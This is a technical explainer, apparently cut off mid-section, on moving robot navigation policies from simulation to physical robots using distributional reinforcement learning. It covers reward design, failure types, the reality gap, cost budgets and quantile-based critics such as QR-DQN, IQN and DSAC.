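# Safe transfer from simulation to physical robots of navigation policies learned with distributional reinforcement learning

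## Navigation learned in simulation and what counts as a failure

Reinforcement learning builds control software by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. Roboticists use it for navigation, which means moving a machine from one place to another without hitting anything. Most of the trial and error takes place in simulation, and the finished software then has to work on a physical robot, where the wheels, sensors and floors never quite match the simulated ones. Researchers call this step sim-to-real transfer. *NavRL++* (2026), a paper on improving it for navigating robots, describes it as a "fundamental and unresolved challenge".

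Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the full distribution of an action's possible outcomes, where ordinary reinforcement learning predicts only their average. A robot can use this distribution to choose actions based on their bad outcomes, which researchers have proposed as a protection against errors in the simulator.

### One robot and its task

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) sent a wheeled robot along a 53.7-metre course through an office. The robot had to pass a series of waypoints, ending at its goal, without touching an obstacle.

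The *state* of this task is everything that affects what happens next, namely the positions of the waypoints and the position, velocity and acceleration of every obstacle. The robot never has all this information. It receives an *observation* of 190 numbers. Of these, 180 are range readings, one for every two degrees of the circle, each giving the distance to the nearest obstacle within three metres. Six more locate the next two waypoints, and four give the robot's current velocity and the last velocity commanded. Because the observation leaves out things like a person behind a door or a trolley four metres away, it is called a *partial observation*. The physical robot observes even less, because its four depth cameras all face forward and together cover a little under 90 degrees. Choi and colleagues therefore pass the history of observations through a network layer with memory, so that a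 chair that is no longer in view can still affect the next move.

An *action* consists of a forward speed between −0.2 and 0.6 metres per second and a turning rate of up to 90 degrees per second. The physical robot picks a new action every 0.15 seconds. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to an action.

After each action comes a *reward*. In this design the robot loses 0.02 at every step, gains 10 on coming within 15 centimetres of the goal, and loses 10 for a collision. It also earns a running reward equal to its speed toward the next waypoint, with a bonus of 20 percent for driving nearly straight. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over a run, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ:

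return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Choi and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a collision on the next step counts for nearly its full 10 points, while a collision 100 steps away (15 seconds of driving) counts for about 3.7.

### How trial and error improves the policy

Training adjusts two neural networks. The *actor* chooses the action, and the *critic* estimates the return that will follow. At first, both networks' outputs are useless and the robot drives into obstacles. At every step, the program stores what the robot observed, what it did, what reward it got and what it observed next.

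The program draws a batch of steps from this store and uses it to correct the critic. The critic's estimate for an action should equal the reward that followed plus 0.99 times its estimate for the next step. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ends this calculation at a collision, so if the robot hits a door frame, the correct estimate for its last action is the penalty, −10. If we ignore the small rewards for progress, the correct estimate is −9.9 for the action before that and about −9.8 for the one before that. Over many batches, the penalty spreads back to the point where the robot could still have turned away.

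The program then shifts the actor toward actions with higher estimates, lets the robot drive again with some randomness in its choices, and repeats. Choi and colleagues made 100,000 such updates on 5,000 *episodes*, or runs, in 500 generated environments. An ordinary critic learns the average return, so the resulting policy is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it chooses actions by their average return alone.

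### Why the training happens in simulation

The most obvious reason to train in simulation is the amount of driving required. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained each navigation policy for 100 million steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 116 days of continuous driving. For most of these policies, they ran 4,096 simulated robots at once.

Collisions are the other reason to train in simulation. In one set of training runs by Wang and colleagues, lasting roughly 50,000 steps, the robot collided 231 times even though the scene restarted after two collisions. Each collision could damage a physical robot, and somebody would have to carry it back to its starting place. Simulated collisions do no damage, so Wang and colleagues let the simulated robot continue after its first collision and try the same obstacle again. Policies allowed two collisions per episode reached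 set levels of success in at least 36.7 percent fewer steps than policies trained under the usual rule, which restarts the episode at the first collision. Policies allowed fifty did worse than those trained under the usual rule. In the tests after training, any collision ended the run as a failure, as it would for a robot working in a building.

*Zero-shot transfer* means running the simulation-trained policy on the robot without further training. A policy that transfers zero-shot may still fail often. *RangeNav* (2026) reports successful zero-shot runs in poor light and around pedestrians, on a robot whose payload box hid part of the laser scan. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues, 2025), a small wheeled robot had ten trials on each of four obstacle courses and succeeded in 10, 10, 8 and 7. Those are good results,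 but the robot always started in fairly open space, and the team had used feedback from physical tests to adjust the laser sampling and retrain. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), a camera-guided robot succeeded in 60 percent of indoor trials and 40 percent of outdoor trials, with ten trials in all, and the obstacles it hit included a small square curb.

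### Kinds of failure

Nearly every navigation paper counts *collisions* as failures. A single collision rate doesn't show what the robot hit, which matters a good deal. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) gives an unusually careful breakdown, with separate rates for adults, children, bicycles and fixed obstacles.

A *fall or rollover* happens when the robot drives off an edge or tips on a ramp or kerb. The office robot's observation describes the obstacles around it. If the software that converts camera images into range readings detects only objects that rise above the floor, a descending staircase appears in the observation as free floor.

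*Leaving the permitted area* may involve no contact. The robot can roll through an open door into a laboratory or out to the loading bay while every range reading looks normal. The reward that Choi and colleagues used has no term for this or for tipping over, which was reasonable for their office test. But *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists missing terms among the common faults of reward functions, since an outcome with no term does not affect the reward.

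A robot fails by *never arriving* when it gets stuck, circles or waits until time runs out, usually because there is a wall between it and the goal. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (2026) deals with the resulting *local minima*, places where every small move takes the robot further from the goal, although a longer route around the wall would reach it.

Policies trade these failures against each other, and the success rate does not reveal the trade. Jestel and colleagues trained policies on different types of computer-generated map and tested each on 1,000 new maps of every type. These are the results on maps that combine open areas, narrow corridors and scattered obstacles, in percent of runs:

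| Maps used in training | Reached goal | Collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space with scattered obstacles | 50.5 | 49.3 | 0.2 |
| Mazes | 41.9 | 17.4 | 40.7 |
| All four types | 93.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The open-space policy has a higher success rate than the maze policy, but it also crashes almost three times as often. For a robot that shares corridors with people, the maze policy is surely the better choice, though neither is good. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, notes more generally that two policies with equal success rates can differ in robustness, and that some kinds of failure are critical on a physical robot.

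Jestel and colleagues saw the same split when they ran their policies on a physical robot in a maze-like course. The open-space policy drove straight at the goal and hit the dividing wall. The policy trained on all four types entered a dead end, came out, entered it again and never reached the goal. A version with a memory layer reached it. They describe one run of each, which is little evidence of how often these failures occur.

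### Equal returns, unequal crash rates

Choi and colleagues compared a standard risk-neutral policy with a cautious one over 500 simulated test episodes each, with only 18 of the 180 range readings switched on. The cautious policy chose actions by the average of the worst quarter of predicted outcomes, a measure called CVaR. The risk-neutral policy collected an average total reward of 491.8 per episode and the cautious one 487.8. Totals varied by around 100 points between episodes, so the gap of 4 is negligible. But the risk-neutral policy averaged 1.62 collisions per episode, while the cautious one averaged 0.19.

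The reward function explains how this can happen. A robot driving straight at a waypoint at full speed earns 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.02, or 0.70 per step. A collision subtracts 10, which is what the robot earns in 14 such steps, or about two seconds. The risk-neutral policy therefore lost about 14 points per episode, out of nearly 500, to its extra collisions and made them up elsewhere, presumably by driving faster. An average over runs does not show that the policy gained points from speed and lost them by hitting furniture.

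To test for this, Knox and colleagues recommend finding the crash risk at which two choices have equal value under the reward function, and asking whether a person would accept that risk. Wang and colleagues give 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and no penalty for running out of time. Suppose a robot can either stand still or try a narrow gap, with a chance p of crashing. Ignoring discounting and the small rewards for progress, standing still is worth zero and the attempt is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, so the attempt is worth more whenever p is below one half. No building manager would accept a crash risk that high. Salimpour and colleagues set the same fixed penalty of 30 points for crashing and for running out of time, so by those terms a robot that is stuck anyway does no worse by hitting a wall. Both teams chose these numbers to make learning work, not as a judgement about acceptable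 risk. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on autonomous driving and found that most of the reward functions failed this test and two others.

Choi and colleagues tried the natural remedy, a heavier penalty for collisions. Doubling the penalty cut collisions from 1.23 to 0.81 per episode with the 18 sparse readings, but only from 1.60 to 1.58 with the forward wedge of readings that the physical robot has. A designer therefore cannot tell in advance what crash rate a heavier penalty will produce.

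Returns also can't be used to compare methods that define reward differently, as *Hybrid Motion Planning* notes of its own results. Such methods can still be compared by their collision and arrival rates, provided they are tested under the same conditions.

### Costs and budgets

Another approach counts harmful events separately from the reward. A *cost* c is a number that records harm at each step, for instance 1 when the robot collides and 0 otherwise. A *budget* d is the limit that the designer sets on its expected total. The task then becomes a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. (A Markov decision process is the loop of states, actions and rewards described above, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The learner has to find a policy that solves

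maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over runs. If the designer wants a plain count of collisions, the cost takes a discount factor of 1.

If the office robot is limited to 0.2 collisions per episode, the cautious policy qualifies with 0.19, but the risk-neutral policy, with 1.62, does not, however much reward it earns. The designer can add a separate limit on leaving the permitted area. The reward is still needed to get the robot to its destination, because a robot that stands still will usually meet every such limit.

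The constraint applies to an average, so a hundred runs satisfy it equally well whether twenty of them have one collision each or one has twenty collisions and the rest have none. The average covers the runs used in training, which are simulated for a policy trained in simulation. Wang and colleagues use the term "collision budget" differently, to mean the number of collisions after which the simulator restarts the scene. That number does not limit how often the finished policy may crash.

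### Chance and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty can make the office robot's run unsafe. The first, *aleatoric* uncertainty, is chance variation that remains however much the robot learns. For example, someone may step out from behind a door. After ten thousand trips down the corridor, the robot could estimate very well how often this happens at that door, but it still couldn't tell from its range readings whether it will happen on the next trip.

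*Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce. If cleaners have waxed the floor, the robot needs a longer distance to stop. A dozen braking tests on that floor would measure the new distance, but another million simulated episodes would not, because the simulator calculates braking distance from the grip the programmer set. The programmer can draw the grip at random for each episode (domain randomization), which exposes the policy to slippery floors but leaves the grip of this particular floor unmeasured. A return distribution learned with the grip fixed at its dry value can include the person behind the door, if the simulator has such people in it, but it doesn't account for the longer stopping distance on wax.

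## How simulation and the physical robot differ

A simulator computes the result of each action from a model that someone wrote, and that model can be wrong in many ways, for example about how slippery a waxed floor is. The *sim-to-real gap*, or reality gap, is the difference between how the simulator and the physical world respond to the same actions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* distinguishes it from the *performance gap*, the difference between how well a policy does in simulation and on the robot. The two gaps can differ a lot in size, because a policy may tolerate a large error in the robot's mass but fail because of an error in the timing of its motors.

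*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) reports some of the most careful measurements for navigation of how simulation and a physical robot differ. The researchers trained a policy in simulation to steer a 36-kilogram catamaran over floating litter. They then tested it both in simulation and on the water, using the same 15 target positions under 14 conditions, giving 210 matched pairs of trials. A trial succeeded if the boat came within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach. There were no obstacles, so the failures were missed targets rather than collisions.

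### Friction and mass

Wheel grip limits how quickly a wheeled robot can stop. The shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction between the wheels and the floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the simulator sets μ to 0.6 but the waxed floor has a μ of 0.2, the stopping distance at the office robot's top speed of 0.6 metres per second would grow from 3 to 9 centimetres, which a modest safety margin covers. A delivery robot travelling at 3 metres per second would need 2.3 metres instead of 0.8, and would hit any obstacle between those two distances.

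If a simulator models turning inaccurately, the simulated robot ends up to one side of the physical robot's path. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) recorded the control inputs of a powered mobility vehicle and replayed them in a simulator. On complex manoeuvres, the simulated vehicle drifted outward from the physical vehicle's path. A policy trained on that model would learn to correct for a drift that the physical vehicle doesn't have, and would presumably turn it too tightly.

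Extra mass did less harm on the boat. With a 5.2-kilogram payload fixed 10 centimetres off centre, the boat still reached every target, but thruster effort rose by 25 percent on the water, compared with the 9 percent predicted in simulation. A robot with a small battery could run out of charge before arriving.

### Motors and delays

Most simulators have motors respond instantly and in proportion to the command. Physical motors lag, and they usually sit behind the manufacturer's own software, which may limit how fast a command can change. The boat's microcontroller had such a limit, and a switch from full reverse to full forward took up to two seconds. To measure its effect, Batista and colleagues trained a second policy that differed only in that its simulator left the limit out. These are some of their results, with 15 trials behind each percentage:

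| Condition | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the water (%) | Unnecessary turning on the water (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100 | 100 | 0.18 |
| Position data 0.1 seconds late | 100 | 100 | 0.21 |
| Rate limit left out of training | 93 | 73 | 2.15 |
| Rate limit left out, position data late | 67 | 60 | 2.06 |
| Right thruster's commands halved | 100 | 93 | 0.32 |
| Payload 20 centimetres off centre | 100 | 100 | 0.25 |

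The second policy was trained in a simulation where thrust changes instantly. When it commanded the opposite thrust to stop a turn, the old thrust probably persisted long enough for the bow to swing past the target, so the policy had to turn the boat back. The boat weaved through more than 120 degrees of unnecessary turning and used about twice the effort. With only 15 trials, the difference between 93 and 73 percent is three runs and could be due to chance. The weaving is more convincing evidence because it was nearly as strong in simulation as on the water.

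The short delay did no harm on its own, but a robot keeps moving during any delay. The boat's computer took a quarter of a second to turn a camera image into a target position. At 0.6 metres per second, the boat moves 15 centimetres in that time, which is the whole tolerance. Batista and colleagues timestamped each image and corrected for the boat's own movement, which works if the target stays still. A pedestrian covers about 35 centimetres in a quarter of a second, and the robot can correct for that only by predicting where the person is going.

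Batteries add an error that develops more slowly. Their voltage falls under load and with age, which reduces the force the motors can produce. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* notes that simulators rarely model this effect. A robot that climbs a ramp easily in simulation may stall on it at the end of a shift.

### Noise, glass and sunlight

Many simulators add Gaussian noise of fixed variance to each sensor reading. Physical sensor errors depend on the distance, the surface and the light, and they persist from one reading to the next. This persistence can matter more than the size of the errors. If errors are independent, a policy with memory can discount one bad reading among ten, but a glass door causes the same error in every scan. Most of the laser light passes through the glass, so the scanner measures the distance to the wall behind it, and the robot drives into the door.

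Sunlight causes a similar blind spot. Some depth cameras project infrared light and measure distance from its reflection. Sunlight also contains infrared, so the camera may return no distance near a bright window. If the software treats a missing reading as open space, the observation shows a clear path even where there is an obstacle.

The boat still reached every target when Batista and colleagues shifted the target's position in the camera image by up to 50 pixels, about five times the detection error they had seen in the field. However, they drew a new shift for every image, twice a second, so the errors tended to cancel out. The camera's ordinary errors also misplaced a target by about a metre from six metres away but by less than 10 centimetres within two metres, so the boat could correct its course as it approached, unlike a robot heading for a glass door.

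### Wind, people and buildings

Simulated water is still unless the programmer adds a current. In a current, a policy trained on still water points the bow at the target and lets the boat drift downstream. Batista and colleagues applied random pushes of up to 0.3 newtons in training to imitate wind and currents. Without water resistance or any correction, a steady sideways push of 0.3 newtons would carry the boat 15 centimetres off course in about six seconds. None of the 14 test conditions added wind or current, so the trials don't show how much of either the policy can withstand.

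Simulated people usually move in fixed patterns and react to the robot in simple ways. If they always step aside, a policy can learn that driving straight at them brings no penalty. A physical robot running that policy could then hit someone who doesn't step aside because they are looking at a phone.

Simulated buildings are tidier than physical ones and have simplified collision shapes. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites earlier work in which policies took shortcuts through space that a physical robot could not cross. Such a policy performs well in simulation but drives into an obstacle in the building. The test for success can also be wrong, a mismatch that *Physical AI* (2026) calls an objective gap. For instance, if the simulator ends each run at the goal, a run can count as a success even though the robot was still at full speed and needed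 the space behind the goal to stop.

### How small errors add up

*Physical AI* notes that any of these gaps grows when the policy is in control, since each action depends on the situation that the last error produced. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a standard result to limit how far this can go. For a fixed policy, the difference between its expected discounted cost on the robot and in simulation is at most

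c_max/(1−γ) × (ε₀ + γε_T/(1−γ))

where c_max is the largest possible cost of one step and γ is the discount factor for costs. ε₀ is the mismatch in starting states. ε_T is the mismatch in transitions, meaning in what follows an action, averaged over the situations that the policy meets in simulation. Both use the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments assign to any one event. If the wheels slip on one step in a thousand on the physical floor, never slip in the simulator, and everything else matches, ε_T is 0.001.

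The formula follows from two sums. The total cost from any point onward is at most c_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c_max/(1−γ), so a single mismatch can change it by at most this amount. A mismatch at the start has weight ε₀, and a mismatch at each later step has weight ε_T, discounted by how late it comes. The later weights add up to γε_T + γ²ε_T + … = γε_T/(1−γ).

If c_max = 1, γ = 0.99, ε₀ = 0 and ε_T = 0.001, the largest possible total cost is 1/0.01 = 100 and the term in brackets is 0.99 × 0.001/0.01 = 0.099. The bound therefore allows a difference of 9.9, so a policy with an expected cost of 2 in simulation could have an expected cost of 11.9 on the robot. With γ = 0.999, the same mismatch allows a difference of 999 out of a possible 1,000, so the bound is useless.

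The difference of 9.9 is a worst case, reached only if every mismatch moves the robot from a situation with no further cost into one with the maximum cost at every later step. Most wheel slips shift the robot by a few centimetres, which the next action corrects. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the total cost is at most 1, and the same reasoning gives a difference of at most 0.099, which is still about ten percentage points of discounted collision probability.

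The mismatch is also very hard to measure. Total variation ignores distance, so two deterministic environments that place the robot a millimetre apart have the maximum mismatch of 1. The result also assumes that the policy receives the full state and that costs are the same in both environments, so it does not directly cover the glass door, where the robot moves exactly as simulated but the observation is wrong.

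A simulator that is more optimistic than the real building is more dangerous than one that is harsher, which only makes the policy more careful than it needs to be. Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the simulators in their experiments optimistic.

### Measuring the robot

The most direct remedy is *system identification*, which means measuring the physical robot and setting the simulator's parameters to match. Batista and colleagues held the boat in place to measure its thrust at fixed commands, and found the rate limit by probing the microcontroller's signals to the motors. The engineers working on the mobility vehicle recorded five manoeuvres, from a straight line to a figure of eight. They then tuned the simulated vehicle until its replayed paths matched the recordings, which eliminated the outward drift.

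This method can only set parameters that the model contains. No thrust curve would have reproduced a two-second lag, so somebody had to suspect the lag first. Different settings can also fit the same recordings. Doubling both the mass and the motor force leaves the simulated robot's acceleration unchanged, but the two versions behave differently when loaded with ten kilograms of parcels. Measured values also go out of date. For example, the litter boat's mass changes during a single trip as its net fills.

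### Randomizing the simulator

*Domain randomization* can vary many physical and sensor parameters besides floor grip, so that the physical robot may resemble one of the training simulators. During training, Batista and colleagues applied random pushes and randomly drew position errors of up to 3 centimetres, heading errors of up to 1.4 degrees, shifts in the centre of mass of up to 5 centimetres and changes in thruster strength of up to 10 percent. The policy missed only one target in 15 when the right thruster's commands were halved, a larger change than it had trained on.

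Training on a wider range of conditions makes a policy work on more robots but also makes it slower. With one metre of clear floor ahead, a robot can travel at 3.4 metres per second and still stop if the coefficient of friction is 0.6, but only at 1.0 metre per second if it is 0.05. A policy that cannot tell the two floors apart must keep to the lower speed on both or risk crashing on the slippery one. Batista and colleagues kept the water's resistance at its measured value partly to avoid making the range of training conditions too large.

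Training on the average over simulators can also hide dangerous conditions. Suppose the robot never collides on the 95 percent of simulated floors that grip well, but collides twice per run on the 5 percent that are icy. The average is 0.1 collisions per run, which is within a budget of 0.2, but in a building with an icy floor the robot still collides twice per run. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives averaging as one reason why domain randomization can underestimate the true cost, and adds a penalty wherever the randomized simulators disagree.

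The worst weakness of randomization is that it can't vary a parameter the simulator doesn't have. The boat policy that weaved had trained with the same randomization as the successful one, but random changes in thruster strength, centre of mass and outside forces did not make up for a missing rate limit.

### Memory and learned corrections

A policy with memory can lose less performance from wide randomization ranges by inferring which simulator it is in. A robot that gains speed slowly when commanded to full speed is probably heavy or slipping, and the memory layer can learn to retain this information for choosing later actions. According to As and colleagues, only policies that use the history are formally complete under domain randomization, so the best possible policy may need it.

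Memory works only if the robot gets the evidence before it is in danger. A robot that rolls from dry concrete onto wax at a steady speed learns little about the grip until it brakes, and by then it may be too late. Memory is not always necessary. The boat's policy received only the boat's current motion, the target's position and the policy's last command, and once trained with the rate limit, it reached every target in undisturbed conditions.

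Another option is to correct the simulator with data from the robot. A *residual model* is a network trained on the differences between simulated and recorded movement, and its output is added to the simulator's prediction at each step. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes one that supplies the forces an aerodynamic model leaves out for fast quadrotors. It recommends such models when the simulator's basic assumptions are wrong and no parameter setting would help. Recordings of normal driving contain few skids and near-collisions, so the correction is least reliable in the situations that matter most for safety. Training may also steer the policy toward any errors in the correction that raise its reward.

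### A second simulator before the robot

A policy can learn the quirks of one physics engine, so some teams test it in a different simulator before the physical trials. Batista and colleagues trained in Isaac Lab, which is built on NVIDIA's robot simulator, and tested in Gazebo, which has separate physics. Gazebo reproduced the weaving, but only because the team had already found the rate limit and programmed it in. They also gave both simulators the same measured coefficients for the water, so the test would not have revealed an error in those coefficients. Hsu and colleagues go further in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023), which Tangri and Calliess describe as adding a high-fidelity intermediate environment and a learned safety shield.

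Salimpour and colleagues used the same approach with wheeled robots. They trained the policy in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, running 64 environments at once. The policy received laser ranges, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's last speeds. Training failed when moving obstacles were present from the start, even with a memory layer, but worked when the team began with fixed obstacles and added moving ones later.

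They then moved the policy to Gazebo through ROS 2, the open-source software that passes messages between a robot's sensors, programs and motors. This step tests both the policy and the software that will run on the robot. They compared versions of the policy with and without memory against Nav2, the standard navigation software for ROS 2, over ten runs of one path. All three did about equally well among fixed obstacles. When a box moved across the path at 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second, the version with memory did best and consistently avoided it.

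The physical robot was a TurtleBot 4 Lite, a model that the team had not used in training. The team reported no matching Gazebo runs of its four courses of fixed obstacles, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 8 and 7 successes on the two harder ones comes from the sim-to-real gap rather than the courses themselves. The team also did not run Nav2 on the physical robot. Motion-capture cameras supplied the robot's position, which removed positioning error that the robot would have in most buildings. On the hardest course, even the successful runs came within 25 centimetres of an obstacle, the distance that had counted as a collision in training.

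The policy was less reliable when people walked unpredictably in front of the robot, because of differences in the size, speed and direction of moving obstacles. The team concluded that it might need retraining and a different reward. One problem was that the laser readings were three degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 10 centimetres at a distance of two metres, roughly the width of a lower leg. The team later changed the sampling because of narrow moving obstacles, after the policy had already been through both simulators.

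## How a robot learns the distribution of outcomes

A person steps into the robot's path on only a few runs. An ordinary critic averages the returns from all runs into one estimate. A *distributional critic* instead learns the *return distribution*, the probabilities of the different returns that can follow an action.

The critic has no correct distribution to copy, so it builds each estimate from its own estimate for the next step, as an ordinary critic does with averages. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, base their method on the *distributional Bellman equation*:

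Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′,A′)

Z(s,a) is the random return after the robot takes action a in state s, R is the next reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The sign =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution, so the return from the current state and action is distributed like the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state and action. The randomness comes from the reward, the next state and action, and everything that happens afterwards.

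Suppose the office robot drives past a door at full speed, earning 0.70 on this step. With probability 0.9, the corridor stays clear and the rest of the run is worth 40. With probability 0.1, someone steps out, the robot hits them, and the run ends with a reward of −10. The return distribution at the door then has two values: 0.70 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.3 with probability 0.9, and 0.70 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.2 with probability 0.1. The average is 35.35, which no possible run returns.

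### Fixed bins

A neural network outputs a list of numbers, so the designer has to decide how those numbers will describe a distribution. In C51, a program by Bellemare and colleagues, the network outputs a probability for each of 51 fixed possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10.

An update moves C51's 51 return values off their fixed grid. If the reward is 0.70 and γ is 0.99, a next-step return of 2.0 becomes 0.70 + 1.98 = 2.68, which lies between the bins at 2.4 and 2.8. C51 splits the probability of that return between the two bins according to distance, giving 30 percent to 2.4 and 70 percent to 2.8, the nearer bin. It does this for all 51 values, then shifts the network's probabilities toward the result.

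The split preserves the average but turns one value into two. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) points out that this makes C51 overestimate the spread. For robots, a worse problem is that the designer must choose the range in advance. The office robot's discounted return approaches 70 on a long run at full speed, so a range ending at 10 would put excellent and mediocre runs in the same top bin. Stretching the 51 bins from −10 to 70 would cover all the runs, but neighboring bins would be 1.6 points apart.

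### Fixed quantiles

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) reversed this arrangement with QR-DQN, a program that fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. If the network has five outputs, each represents a fifth of the runs, and the network learns the return in the middle of that fifth. These five returns are the 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent *quantiles*, where the 10 percent quantile is the return that 10 percent of runs fall below. The outputs can take any value, so the range of returns doesn't need preset limits.

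The network learns each quantile through the *quantile regression loss*. For a quantile fraction τ, and with u standing for the target minus the current estimate, the loss is

ρ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

For the 10 percent quantile, τ is 0.1. A target 10 points above the estimate has a loss of 1, while a target 10 points below it has a loss of 9. Training moves the estimate to reduce the total loss, so each target below the estimate pulls it down with weight 0.9 and each target above pulls it up with weight 0.1. If 30 percent of the targets lie below the estimate, the downward pull is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the upward pull is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The estimate therefore falls until 10 percent of the targets lie below it, where both pulls equal 0.09.

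The targets come from the distributional Bellman equation. For each stored step, the program takes every quantile predicted for the next step, multiplies it by γ and adds the reward. It then compares each target with every current estimate. In tests on Atari games, QR-DQN had 200 quantiles per action, so each step required 40,000 comparisons.

### Any quantile on request

*Implicit quantile networks* (IQN) take the quantile fraction τ as an input. Given an observation and τ = 0.1, the network outputs the 10 percent quantile for each action. Given τ = 0.03, it outputs the 3 percent quantile, although it has no separate output for that quantile. The network uses 64 cosine functions to turn τ into a list of numbers, then multiplies these by the features it has extracted from the observation.

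During training, the program draws random fractions between 0 and 1 for both the estimates and the targets, and applies the same loss to each pair of estimate and target. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues found that eight of each gave most of the long-term benefit. To choose an action, IQN draws 32 fractions and averages the quantiles at those fractions. If it draws them only from the range 0 to α, the result estimates CVaR instead of the overall average, so the designer can change how cautious the robot is by adjusting α, without changing the network.

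The reported median scores on 57 Atari games were 178 percent of a human baseline for C51, 193 percent for QR-DQN and 218 percent for IQN, compared with 79 percent for DQN, an earlier program that learns only averages. All four chose actions by average return, so caution cannot explain the improvement. One suggested explanation is that predicting quantiles helps the network learn useful features, but Choi and colleagues note that there is little evidence for this. The scores are a reason to expect better learning from a distributional critic, but they provide very little evidence about safety.

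### Continuous speeds and steering

All three programs calculate a value for every action and pick the action with the highest value, which works for a joystick with 18 positions. The office robot can move at any speed and turning rate within its limits, so a program can't calculate a value for every combination.

*Distributional soft actor-critic*, or DSAC, solves this by adding an actor. The critic takes the speed and turning rate as inputs along with the observation and τ. The program can then calculate whether a slightly lower speed would raise the critic's estimate, and adjust the actor in that direction. "Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping the actor's choices varied, which encourages exploration. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) gives the equation, from work by Ma and colleagues in 2020:

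Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γ[Z(S′,A′) − λ log π(A′|S′)]

Here π(A′|S′) is the actor's probability density for the next action, and λ (written α in the papers) sets the size of the bonus. An action that the actor rarely chooses has a low density, so it gets a larger bonus.

For each update, the program draws a stored step and uses the actor to choose the next action. It computes target quantiles with a delayed copy of the critic, which keeps the targets from shifting at every update, and trains the critic with the quantile loss. It then adjusts the actor toward actions whose sampled quantiles have a higher average, or a higher CVaR if the designer wants caution. Choi and colleagues used a version that also takes the risk level as an input.

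The actor tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. DSAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their values for each target quantile. This reduces overestimation, but the resulting distribution is no longer a plain estimate of what will happen. The quantiles also include the entropy bonus as well as the reward. A designer who wants to use the 5 percent quantile to forecast bad runs would do better to train a separate critic without either adjustment.

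*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) describes a different algorithm with the same name. It learns a continuous return distribution, mainly to reduce overestimation. Its successor, *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023), assumes that this distribution is Gaussian, or a bell curve. This makes the average easy to read off, but it represents collisions poorly. In the door example, the true distribution has an average of 35.35 and a standard deviation of 14.85. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation gives a return of −9.2 or worse a probability of about 0.13 percent, but the true probability is 10 percent.

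### Guarantees for a fixed policy

The theory is strongest when the critic evaluates a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues measure the critic's error with the *Wasserstein distance*, which in its simplest form is the average gap between two distributions' quantiles at the same fractions. Suppose two critics predict different distributions of return from the next step. Adding the same reward to both distributions leaves the gap unchanged, and multiplying both by γ shrinks it by that factor. Averaging over possible next states can't make the gap larger than the largest one for any of those states. One update of every state and action therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 such updates reduce it to 1 percent of its initial size, whatever the starting estimates.

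Dabney, Rowland and colleagues proved that the same factor holds when the program keeps only a fixed number of quantiles, if the error is measured by the largest gap instead of the average one. The updates then converge to a single approximation of the true distribution. Both proofs assume exact updates, but a robot learns from sampled steps. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers sampled learning with fixed bins, and *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) covers it with quantiles.

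Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data it takes to learn the distribution of outcomes using quantiles. With m quantiles and n samples of every state and action, the error scales roughly as √(m/n). Halving the error therefore takes four times the data, and keeping the same error with twice as many quantiles takes twice the data. The proofs assume a finite table of states that the program can sample at will, so they don't hold for the neural network that a robot with 190 continuous readings needs. Even for linear functions, which are much simpler, *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) obtained a weaker performance bound than the one for learning the average alone.

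### What improvement of the policy breaks

Training changes the policy while the critic is learning that policy's distribution of returns. Bellemare and colleagues showed that when a policy chooses actions by their average return, the average converges to the best possible value, but the distribution may not converge.

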